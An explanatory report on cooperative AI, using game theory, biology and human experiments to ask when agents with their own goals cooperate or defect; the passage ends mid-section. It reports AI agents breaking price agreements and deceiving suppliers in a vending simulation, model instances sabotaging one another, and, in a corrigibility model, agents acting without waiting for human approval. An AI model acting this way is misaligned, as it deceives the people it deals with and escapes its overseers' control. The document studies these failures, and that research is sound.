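# Whether an AI agent with goals of its own would cooperate or defect

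## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. People and companies now give such agents tasks that involve dealing with other people and other agents, from arranging meetings to trading assets, and some of the agents will have goals that the others do not share. Researchers in a young field called cooperative AI study when such agents work with others for a joint gain. They take most of their terms from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An agent cooperates when it accepts a loss to give the others a larger gain, and defects when it takes the action that is better for itself and worse for the group. The question is how to judge whether a capable agent will cooperate or defect, and whether anyone can build cooperation into it.

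A test from the summer of 2026 offers a small example. Andon Labs, a company that builds evaluations for AI agents, has language models run a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores them on their final bank balance (*Vending-Bench 2*). In a multiplayer version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ran rival machines on one busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch's account, reports that Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The other two agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

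A price cut of just one cent a bottle won over the other sellers' customers. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, and the next day Opus also cut its price to $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for the breach. Management accepted complaints throughout but never acted on one. Over the whole series, Opus broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one, Vending Times reported.

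This is anecdotal evidence. The models knew that they were in a simulation, and Inc. Russia reports that the researchers themselves did not think the runs a sufficient basis for comparing how trustworthy the models are. But the structure is clear enough. Each agent wanted a high balance for itself and had no reason to want one for its rivals. An arrangement that promised a profit to all three was available, and each could keep it or break it. ("Wanted" means only that the system picked actions that served the goal. Andon Labs had assigned the goal, but the incentives would be the same whatever its origin.)

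### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists call the smallest form of this problem, with two players and two actions, the prisoner's dilemma. Historians usually credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the story, in which a prosecutor tempts each of two prisoners to confess against the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, current version 2025) adds a gentler story with the same structure. Bill has a blue cap, Rose has a red one, and each would prefer the other's color. Each may keep the cap or give it to the other.

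Suppose that each values the cap in hand at 1 and the other's cap at 2. If both give, each ends with a cap worth 2. If both keep, each has a cap worth 1. If Bill keeps his while Rose gives hers away, he has both caps, worth 3, and she has nothing. Giving is cooperating and keeping is defecting, which yields this table, with the agent's payoff first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
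|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, uses the same numbers. It describes cooperating as giving up 1 unit so that the other player receives 2. Each act of cooperation therefore adds 1 to the pair's total, which is 2 if both defect, 3 if one cooperates and 4 if both do.

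Now take the agent's side of the table. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in either case, so the agent has no need to guess which case it is in. Writing *u* for the agent's payoff, with its own action first and its partner's second:

*u*(D, C) = 3 > *u*(C, C) = 2, and *u*(D, D) = 1 > *u*(C, D) = 0.

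A dominant action is one that is best for a player whatever the others do, and here that action is to defect. Both players face the same payoffs, so both defect, and each gets 1 when both could have had 2 by cooperating.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could move from 2 to 3 by defecting alone. Nor is the outcome with one cooperator, who could move from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because a player who cooperates alone drops from 1 to 0. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, as both players rise from 1 to 2. Any move from one of the other three outcomes makes at least one player worse off, so the only equilibrium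 is also the only outcome that both players could improve on by switching together.

The argument assumes only that a player knows its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. It does not depend on distrust, because an agent that is certain its partner will cooperate still gains by defecting. A promise that can be broken without penalty does not help either, because it leaves the payoffs unchanged. Game theorists call such announcements cheap talk, and Sol's offer of a price floor was an example. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports an experiment on this point, in which language models publicly announce an action before choosing one. The researchers worked out in advance every opportunity to profit by breaking the announcement.

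The argument assumes that the game is exactly the one in the table. Tewolde and colleagues say that rational players ought to defect unless the game has added mechanisms or the players use "meta-reasoning". Repeated play is one such mechanism, since a partner can respond to a defection in later rounds. As an example of meta-reasoning, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, consider an agent that meets a near-copy of itself. The agent may cooperate because it reasons that the copy will probably choose as it does, which leaves 2 each or 1 each as the realistic outcomes. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Humans hardly ever face this case, but AI agents might, because software is easy to copy.

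### Self-interested, private and undisclosed

In game theory, a self-interested player acts on its own goals, whatever they are. Those goals may be generous, so the term doesn't imply greed. A payoff measures how well an outcome serves the player's goals.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example with two charitable funds, each of which has a final $10,000 to give away. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar. Fund 1 values cleaning the streets of Town 1 at 3 units per dollar, and Fund 2 values cleaning the streets of Town 2 at the same rate. If both give to the climate, each counts 2 × $20,000, or 40,000 units. If both give locally, each counts 30,000. If Fund 1 gives locally while Fund 2 gives to the climate, Fund 1 counts 30,000 for its streets and 20,000 for the other fund's climate donation, 50,000 in all, and Fund 2 counts only 20,000. Subtracting 20,000 from every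 figure and dividing by 10,000 gives payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, without changing which outcomes each fund prefers. The two funds are in exactly the same position as Bill and Rose, even though neither has a selfish aim.

The dilemma therefore comes from the difference between the players' goals. Suppose both players have the same goal, to maximize the total for the pair. If the partner cooperates, cooperating yields 4 and defecting yields 3. If the partner defects, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 2. Cooperation is then the dominant action. Players whose goals are kind but different still face the dilemma, so making an agent benevolent in some general way may not solve it.

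"Private goals" is also ambiguous. It can mean goals that the agent has and the others do not share, or goals that the agent hides. This report uses "private goals" in the first sense and calls them "undisclosed goals" when the agent also conceals them. The prisoner's dilemma requires only that the goals be unshared. If Bill and Rose published their preferences in full, keeping the cap would still be the dominant strategy for each. In the vending machine case, Sol concealed its plan to undercut, but its rivals could safely assume that it wanted money. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) does list private information among the factors that can lead to deception and conflict. But an agent may still defect after disclosing all its goals, or have every reason to cooperate while concealing one.

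### Coordination, alignment and collusion

Cooperation differs from coordination, in which the parties want the same thing and only need to make their actions compatible. Drivers, for example, don't much mind whether they keep left or right, as long as everyone does the same. Hammond and colleagues tested a similar case by training one copy of the now-superseded GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule of pulling left. Neither model had anything to gain from blocking the vehicle, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

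Drivers who only need to agree on a side of the road can solve their problem by talking. If one announces "left", the others follow, since nobody gains by lying or by ignoring the announcement. In a prisoner's dilemma the announcement is cheap talk, because a player who promises to cooperate still gains by defecting. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) therefore treats "mere coordination" as a particularly easy case, but an uncommon one, since goals seldom match perfectly. Goals match only if the parties rank the outcomes identically, so two players who want a prize that only one can win do not have matching goals. In situations of pure conflict, one side's gain is the other's loss, and according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) no cooperation is possible. The wide range of situations between these extremes, including the prisoner's dilemma, involves mixed motives. Hammond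 and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that allows a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, so the term covers even two agents that quietly defect on each other.

Alignment, unlike cooperation, is between an agent and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. An agent is aligned if it wants what its principal wants. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses an example of self-driving cars to separate failures of control from failures of cooperation. Two cars can each take a motorway or a beachfront road, and either road becomes congested if both choose it. A car that takes the motorway when its passenger would rather see the sea is a failure of control, in this case because the car and passenger want different things. If both cars serve their passengers faithfully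 but jam the same road, they have failed to cooperate. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood prove that failures of cooperation can be arbitrarily bad even when every agent is perfectly aligned and perfectly competent. In some such games, the only Nash equilibrium leaves the principals far below the best result they could get.

Agents can undercut each other even when they all serve the same people, unlike the cars, whose passengers are rivals. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. The lower level sets the quality of the whole service, which is all that people care about. The agents care about it too, but the one that picks the lower level also gets a bonus of 4, which they split if they tie. At 7 and 7 each agent gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. The other would then get 8 by matching it at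 6, and 9 by going down to 5. An agent gains by undercutting at every step, much as it did at $2.15, until both reach 0. That is the only equilibrium, and there each agent gets 2 and people get a worthless service. The paper calls this "almost perfect" alignment, which may seem too strong for a bonus of 4 on a scale of 7. However, with more quality levels the bonus becomes as small as one likes relative to the scale, and the only equilibrium is still 0 and 0.

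The converse matters more for an agent with private goals. Such an agent is by definition not fully aligned with the people it deals with, just as Bill does not share Rose's wish for a blue cap. The agent may still cooperate with them if the terms are right.

Collusion is cooperation among agents at the expense of people outside the group or against their instructions. Had all three vending agents kept to the $2.15 floor, they would have cooperated with one another and colluded against their customers, who gained a cent a bottle when Sol broke its word. Whether an act counts as cooperation therefore depends on whose gains and losses one includes, so anyone judging an agent has to specify the group. How an agent treats one group is also weak evidence of how it will treat another. Andon Labs ran the test on newer models in September 2026, and its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*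 (2026) reports that the three did not collude. However, all three deceived their suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

### The order of the judgement

Once the group is named, the first step is to compare the agent's interests with those of the others. If they all rank the outcomes alike, their problem is coordination, and better communication may be enough to solve it. If their rankings differ, one has to work out what the agent gets by cooperating and by defecting, including what happens to it afterwards. For example, the vending agents would have faced different payoffs if management had ever fined anyone.

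Favourable payoffs do not guarantee cooperation, because parties sometimes fight even when both would lose by it, and the causes of such fights need separate study. All of this reasoning also assumes that the agent pursues its goals competently. A real system may act more kindly or more foolishly than its incentives would suggest, so its behaviour has to be measured. Tewolde and colleagues tested recent language models in single-shot dilemmas and found that the models consistently defected.

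It makes sense to intervene only after that. Developers can train the agent to change what it wants or how it tends to act, or someone can change its situation with rules or contracts that alter the payoffs. A fine of 2 for every defection would lower the payoffs for defecting in the table from 3 to 1 and from 1 to −1, so an agent that cared only about its own payoff would cooperate.

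## Does the group's interest match the member's?

Economists who study cooperation in larger groups often use the public goods game. In a small version, three players each hold 1 unit of money. Each decides whether to keep the unit or put it into a common pot, without knowing what the others will do. An organiser then multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally among all three, whether or not they contributed.

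If all three contribute, the pot grows from 3 to 4.5 and each player gets 1.5. If nobody contributes, each still has 1. If one player holds out, the other two raise the pot to 3, which pays everyone 1. The holdout also has its own unit and ends with 2. This table gives a player's payoff in every case:

| | No other player contributes | One other contributes | Both others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
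| **Player contributes** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Player keeps the unit** | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

A player who keeps the unit gets 0.5 more in every column, so keeping it is the dominant action. If all three players keep theirs, each ends with 1 instead of the 1.5 they could have had.

The general rule needs only a little algebra. With *n* players and a multiplier of *m*, each unit in the pot adds *m* to what the group receives, and *m*/*n* of that comes back to the player who contributed it. The group gains from the contribution if *m* is greater than 1. The contributor gains only if *m*/*n* is greater than 1, which means that *m* must exceed *n*. The two interests diverge when

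1 < *m* < *n*.

If the multiplier *m* is below 1, the pot shrinks, and the group and its members all do best if everyone keeps the money. If *m* is above the number of players *n*, each player gains by contributing, even if no one else does. With three players and a multiplier of 4, for example, a contributor gets back 1.33 for every unit they put in.

The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case. For example, two players each have 3 units, which they can contribute in full or not at all, and the multiplier is 4/3. Each gets 4 if both contribute and 3 if neither does. If only one contributes, the other gets 5 and the contributor gets 2. Subtracting 2 from each figure gives the familiar payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0. In either game, a player's incentive to cooperate depends on how much of the benefit of cooperating returns to that player.

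### Larger groups

In the three-player game, half of each contribution comes back to the contributor. With the same multiplier and 100 players, only 1.5 percent does. If one player holds out while the other 99 contribute, the holdout ends with 2.485 and each of the others gets 0.015 less, compared with 0.5 less in the group of three. So as the group grows, a free rider gains more and the other members have less reason to notice.

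Mancur Olson's classic economic study *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that members of a large group will usually fail to act in their common interest, even if they all agree on what it is, unless someone forces them to contribute or rewards them separately for doing so. A small group may manage without such measures, particularly if one member values the result enough to bring it about alone.

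The numbers above apply when members divide a fixed return, but some goods are worth as much to each member of a large group as to each member of a small one. A published fix for a security flaw, for example, is as useful to each of 100 users as it would be to each of three. Suppose that every contribution is worth 0.5 to every member, however many there are. A contributor still loses 0.5 on balance, as in the group of three, so the temptation to defect is unchanged. But in a group of 100, each contribution produces 50 units of benefit, so the group loses far more when a member defects.

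In such a group, three contributors would each end with 1.5 even if the other 97 gave nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that such a subgroup faces a collective action problem of its own, perhaps along with some resentment of the free riders. The three are playing the original game again, since any one of them would get 2 by dropping out. The entry also explains why retaliation works less well in a large group. In an exchange between two people, the victim of an attempted free ride can refuse to go along, but contributors in a large group who stop contributing in protest also hurt themselves.

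### What counts as the group's interest

So far the group's interest has meant the sum of its members' payoffs. Adding payoffs requires a common unit for everyone's gains and losses, and the sum can favour outcomes that some members have good reason to reject. Suppose only one of the three players contributes. That player ends with 0.5 and the others with 1.5 each, for a total of 3.5. The total would have been 3 if nobody had contributed, so by this measure the group is better off when one member is exploited.

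A stricter test is to accept only Pareto improvements. The lone contribution fails it, because the contributor loses 0.5. A move from no contributions to two passes, because the contributors stay at 1 and the holdout rises from 1 to 2, though the holdout takes the whole gain. If the holdout then contributed too, the total would rise from 4 to 4.5, but the holdout would drop from 2 to 1.5. The Pareto test alone therefore gives no grounds for asking the holdout to contribute.

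A third possible meaning of the group's interest is its survival, which can conflict with both of the others. If the members of an investment fund would all do better by closing it and sharing out the money, an agent instructed to keep the fund going would be working against all of them.

Who counts as a member also matters, and for software this is partly a design choice. In the lecture slides *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer asks whether a network of self-driving cars is one agent or many. The designers could give all the cars a shared objective but keep their data separate for privacy. The cars would then have no conflict of interest, though they might get in each other's way because they lack each other's data. Or the designers could pool the data and have each car act for its owner, in which case the cars would all have the same information but might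 still compete for the same road.

### When parts serve a whole

Biology has many examples of parts that serve a whole, and a fairly exact account of when they do. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection favours a gene for helping others if

*rb* > *c*.

Here *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring. Relatedness, *r*, measures roughly how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. For cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, so *r* must be above 1/2. Selection would favour cooperation between clones but not between first cousins, and full siblings are exactly at the threshold.

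The cells of an animal's body are nearly clones, because they all descend from one fertilised egg. Most leave no descendants outside the body, and copies of their genes reach the next generation only through eggs and sperm. In cancer, this arrangement breaks down, and a line of mutated cells multiplies at the expense of the body.

Biologists also analyse cooperation as the outcome of selection at two levels. Free riders leave more offspring than contributors within any mixed group, but a group with many contributors leaves more offspring than a group with few. The second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose two groups of ten play the public goods game with a multiplier of 5, and each player's payoff is their number of offspring. The first group has eight contributors, who get 4 each, and two free riders, who get 5 each. The second has two contributors, who get 1 each, and eight free riders,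 who get 2 each. The proportion of contributors falls from 80 to 76 percent in the first group and from 20 to 11 percent in the second. Yet it rises from 50 to 57 percent across the whole population, because the first group leaves 42 offspring and the second only 18.

With a multiplier of 1.5, contributors would fall to 41 percent of the population. Even the favourable result doesn't last if the groups stay closed, because the contributors' share falls within each group every generation. The groups have to break up from time to time and re-form so that contributors are again mostly with other contributors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether biologists need group selection to explain cooperation or can explain it by individual selection alone. Many theorists regard Hamilton's rule and multilevel selection as two ways of accounting for the same process. On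 either account, cooperation spreads only if its benefits go disproportionately to other cooperators.

AI developers also apply a kind of selection. If a developer keeps or retires a model according to how well all its instances do together, an instance gains nothing by beating the others. If the developer instead rewards each instance for its own apparent contribution, the instances compete with each other again. Anderson (2026), writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that such training encourages free riding and deceptive claims of credit.

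### Copies of one model

Two copies of an AI model run the same program, but this doesn't ensure that they will cooperate as the cells of a body do. Hamilton's rule explains which tendencies natural selection will spread, whereas a copied program can have any goal that its makers or users give it. Whether the copies' interests match depends on whether the goal refers to the same thing in both. Two copies that want the waiting list at a certain hospital to be as short as possible have nothing to fight over and need only coordinate. But if each wants to finish its own task, their goals differ despite the identical wording, and they may compete for the same processor. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), instances of one model sabotaged one another after receiving incompatible tasks.

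Copies whose goals conflict may have another reason to cooperate. Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, imagines an oil trillionaire who writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, each of whom knows that the others can reason equally well. The essay *Hofstadter's Superrationality* quotes the central argument that if reasoning leads one thinker to cooperate, it will lead them all to cooperate, because they are no different as reasoners. Each thinker therefore needs to compare only universal cooperation and universal defection. Hofstadter called such thinking superrational and denied that it relied on any mystical causation, since the choices match only because they come from the same reasoning.

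Causal decision theorists reject the conclusion. In their view, an agent should consider only what its choice causes, and its choice doesn't affect what a copy on another computer does. Defecting adds 1 to the agent's payoff whether the copy cooperates or defects. A barometer reading is good evidence about the weather, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. Evidential decision theorists answer that an agent should choose the action that would give it the best expected outcome once it learned it had taken that action, and an agent that cooperates can expect its copy to cooperate too.

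For the evidential reasoner, the decision depends on how reliable the match is. Let *q* be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as the agent. If the agent cooperates, it gets 2 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, so it expects 2*q*. If it defects, it gets 1 with probability *q* and 3 otherwise, so it expects *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*. Cooperating is better when

2*q* > 3 − 2*q*, or *q* > 3/4.

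At a *q* of 0.9, cooperating yields 1.8 and defecting 1.2. At 0.6 the figures are reversed.

Some of those matches would happen by chance, though. Two unconnected players who each toss a coin to decide make the same choice half the time. *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, an appendix to an essay on superrationality, separates the probability that the two decisions are linked from the probability that an unlinked partner cooperates. With the payoffs used here, its formula favours cooperating when the probability of a link is above 1/2, whatever an unlinked partner would do. If an unlinked partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, a link probability of 1/2 gives a *q* of 3/4.

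When cooperating has a fixed cost and gives the partner a fixed benefit, as in this game, the threshold is the cost divided by the benefit. This is Hamilton's rule with the probability of a link in place of relatedness. The two formulas are alike because both measure how far a cooperator can count on meeting other cooperators. The appendix also includes a case where cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 3, which lowers the threshold to 1/3.

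The calculation can't settle the dispute, because a causal decision theorist accepts the arithmetic but denies that it should guide the choice. Each side has devised bets that the other side's theory handles badly. Conitzer presents one against causal reasoning, in which a predictor who is right 75 percent of the time offers two closed boxes. The predictor has already put $3 in each box that it expects the buyer not to choose. The buyer may open one box for $1 and can't randomise. At least one box must contain money, so a causal reasoner believes that one of them has at least an even chance of holding $3, values it at $1.50 or more, and buys it. But the chosen box holds money only a quarter of the time, so it is worth 75 cents and the buyer loses 25 cents on average. Conitzer also lists bets that together guarantee an evidential reasoner a loss, in a puzzle about a sleeper who forgets having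 been woken.

For AI agents, the more practical issue is which way of reasoning their training produces. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work in which a common type of learning algorithm came to behave more like a causal reasoner, and other work on training methods that lead to evidential behaviour. They add that the philosophical literature gives engineers little guidance on building an agent that cooperates with its copy.

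### Good agents in bad groups

Making every agent both capable and well meaning "still allows game-theoretic tragedies", in Conitzer's words. His example is a finer-grained version of the earlier game in which two agents jointly provide a service and undercut each other for a bonus until the service is worthless. In his version, an agent gains just 1 from each undercut, while the quality users receive falls by 10 points out of 100. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, typical learning algorithms that track only the agent's own payoff would arrive at the same result without anyone planning it.

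The bonus causes all the harm here, because without it neither agent could ever lose by choosing 100. The example shows that a small difference in goals can ruin a group, but it leaves open whether agents with exactly the same goal would be safe.

The group's interest might not match the member's if they disagree about the facts. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it and switch it off. It builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), in which a single agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or stop the action. Suppose the agent thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1 to the human. Acting is worth 1 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 1.5, because a rational human will approve the good action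 and block the bad one. An agent that wants what the human wants, but is unsure what that is, therefore has a reason to wait.

Real overseers make mistakes, so the model includes a parameter *β* for how erratic the human is. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the agent's estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the agent will wait for the human as long as *μ* lies between −*σ*²/2*β* and *σ*²/2*β*. This range narrows as the agent becomes surer of its estimate or trusts the human less. Outside the range, the agent goes ahead without asking or switches itself off.

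Their main example has two agents, each in control of one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who can stop either. Both agents want the firm to profit. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 between them, and the result is the same weighted average of what each campaign would earn alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. With *σ* and *β* both set at 1, the limit for waiting is 0.5, so either agent would consult the manager if the other were switched off. Once both are active, each expects the firm to do as follows, with Agent 1's estimate first:

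| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents are waiting, Agent 1 can raise its estimate from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better to launch too, because its estimate is 0.10 if it launches and 0.03 if it waits. Agent 1 has no reason to go back to waiting, which would lower its estimate from −0.10 to −0.18. Both campaigns therefore go ahead without approval, and this is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises. Each agent launches because, if it waits, the manager may run only the other campaign, which the agent believes is bad. Yet by their own estimates, both agents would do better if both waited.

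The margins in this example are thin, with 0.48 close to the limit of 0.5, but Agrawal and colleagues argue that the problem is general. They prove that corrigible agents make a corrigible group if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, but a small departure from that sum is enough to break this. For example, if acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action now expects 0.55, which is over the limit, so it stops waiting. However, the agents in their model move simultaneously and can't communicate, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that communication or taking turns might help.

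An earlier version of the paper has a milder example, in which two nations' cyber-defence systems each get 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act alone. If only one waits, it gets 2 and the other gets 4. Agrawal and colleagues therefore find two equilibria, one with both waiting and one with both acting. Each system needs reassurance that the other will wait, whereas the advertising agents would break an agreement to wait. Corrigibility can also hold up against an adversary. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) works out what a defending agent must believe about the game and about human rationality to keep asking for supervision.

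Experiments with actual models suggest that a group can also fail because its members overuse a shared system. In work that Anthropic published in August 2026, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They soon set up background programs that queried the system 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The agents had the same incentive as players in a public goods game, because an agent that holds back frees capacity for everyone but gets only a fraction of it.

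Anthropic attributes failures like this partly to similarity. Agents built on one model differ only in their context and in the software around them, so if one makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. When 30 such agents began a programming project at the same moment, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop", though they could have chosen any name. The queue is weaker evidence, since a mixed group of agents might have flooded it too and Anthropic reports no such comparison. The company expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. Anderson still considers correlated failure serious enough that the model monitoring a group of agents should ideally come from a different family.

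Anthropic let its agents communicate during a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and they all settled on the same strategy. Then they all defected at the same time and their rewards collapsed, though Hofstadter's reasoning might suggest that similarity would help. Anthropic reports this in a single sentence, without the payoffs or the number of rounds, so it is weak evidence. But it is consistent with the payoffs for two players who always match, who get either 2 each or 1 each. A *q* of 1 is compatible with both outcomes, and the players get 2 each only if each takes the match into account when it chooses.

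## Does greater intelligence make an agent cooperative?

Intelligent players in a prisoner's dilemma seem unlikely to put up with mutual defection for long. They can see that it is wasteful and look for a way out, such as an enforceable contract. They plan further ahead, so they give more weight to the future partners they would lose by cheating. They also understand others better, so they have a clearer idea of whom to trust. And if there are moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent might discover that exploiting others is wrong and lose its wish to do so.

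The argument that greater intelligence makes an agent cooperative combines three claims: intelligence helps the agent find cooperative arrangements, makes those arrangements beneficial to it, and makes it want them. Any of these can be true without the others. A skilled con artist understands how an honest deal would benefit both sides but still prefers to cheat. An agent that cooperates only for its own benefit will stop when cooperation no longer benefits it.

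### Finding an arrangement and keeping to it

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) tested whether groups of more intelligent people cooperate more. They gave university students an intelligence test and invited them back two days later to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Higher and lower scorers played in separate sessions, and hardly anyone guessed the basis for the split. In each round, both players earned 48 points if they cooperated and 25 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After every round, the game had a 75 percent chance of continuing with the same partner. When it ended, the players moved on to new partners.

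The two groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five games. The rate then climbed to between 80 and 90 percent among the higher scorers but stayed at about 40 percent among the lower scorers. Much of the gap arose because the lower scorers were more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points but put cooperation in later rounds at risk. Proto and colleagues compare this to goal neglect, in which people fail to apply a rule that they know and can state.

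As a check, the researchers also ran a stag hunt, a game in which a player does best to cooperate if their partner cooperates. With no short-term temptation to resist, both groups soon cooperated and kept cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, the groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they agreed that they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. The higher scorers were apparently better at sticking to a plan that served them, but no kinder than the others.

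The higher scorers may also have helped their partners cooperate. In sessions that mixed the two groups, cooperation rose over time among both higher and lower scorers. Cooperation was about 14 percent lower in sessions with only lower scorers. One possible explanation is that the higher scorers taught the others by punishing defection, which they did at least as reliably as the lower scorers. Jones (2008) similarly found that students at universities with higher average admission test scores cooperated more in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, though such universities differ in many other ways.

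### Whether cooperation pays

Intelligence helped these players because the rules made cooperation worthwhile. Suppose a partner cooperates until the first betrayal and defects from then on. A player who betrays this partner gains 2 points once and loses 23 in every later round. With a 75 percent chance of continuing after each round, there are three later rounds on average, so the player loses an average of 69 points to gain 2.

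Proto and colleagues also ran the game with a 50 percent chance of continuing after each round, which meant one later round on average. Betraying a partner who would retaliate therefore gained a player 2 points but lost them an average of 23 later. Yet cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of higher scorers, where it rose.

The risk of trusting the wrong partner may explain this. A player who cooperates in the first round with someone who always defects gets 12 points instead of 25. If every partner either always defects or cooperates until betrayed, opening with cooperation is worthwhile when at least 16 percent of partners are cooperative in the longer games, or 38 percent in the shorter ones. The players could communicate only through their moves, so even a very intelligent player could not know in advance which kind of partner they faced.

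When a game has only one round, a player who defects has no future cooperation to lose. In *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Kanazawa and Fontaine had 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics, play a single anonymous round for up to £5 and then take an intelligence test. Of the players who scored at or below the median, 53 percent cooperated, compared with 37 percent of those above it. Kanazawa and Fontaine argue that human brains evolved for dealings in which the other person would find out about a defection, and that more intelligent people are better at grasping that nobody will find out in this experiment.

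A second part of the experiment fits that idea. Of the players who chose while facing a video of a man playing the same game, 56 percent cooperated, compared with 35 percent of those who faced a blank screen. The video seemed to influence only the lower scorers, but with so few players the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The main result is also fragile, because it is based on about 20 of 38 players cooperating in one group and 11 of 30 in the other, and intelligence had no significant effect among players above the median.

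*Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2009) found more cooperation among higher scorers, in a much larger group and a slightly different game. The 1,066 subjects were training as drivers at an American trucking company. Two players each had $5. The first could send the whole $5 to the second or keep it, and the second could then send back anything up to $5. The experimenters doubled whatever either player sent. Every trainee chose in both roles, and as second player stated how much they would send if the first player sent the $5 and how much if the first player kept it.

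Trainees with higher IQ scores were more likely to send the money. This was often a good investment, because second movers who received $5 sent back $3.73 on average, which doubled to $7.46. Higher scorers were also more willing to take risks and better at predicting how others would behave. On average the trainees expected only half of first movers to send the money, when 67 percent did, and the higher scorers' guesses were closer. Once Burks and colleagues allowed for attitudes to risk and expected repayment, the effect of IQ on sending shrank by a quarter and was significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require.

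The two studies do not really contradict each other. Kanazawa and Fontaine's players chose at the same time and never met again, so a partner had no chance to reward cooperation. The truckers who moved first and Proto's students had partners who could respond. In each case the higher scorers tended towards the choice that paid better under the rules.

The truckers' choices as second movers are harder to explain this way. By then nobody could reward them, so they simply lost any money they returned. Yet higher scorers returned slightly more to a partner who had sent $5, and less to one who had sent nothing. The correlations with IQ were 0.09 and −0.17, so the tendency to withhold money from an ungenerous partner was stronger. Burks and colleagues suggest that more intelligent people may be better at learning norms of reciprocity. If so, this is modest evidence that intelligence can lead people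 to cooperate even when they lose by it, at least in a society that teaches them to return favours.

In all these experiments, the players knew nothing about their partner's abilities, but an advanced AI agent would often know it was cleverer than the person it was dealing with. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of such knowledge on 100 students in Germany, with the same payoffs and the same 75 percent chance of continuing. Some of the students saw their own test score and an approximate score for their partner.

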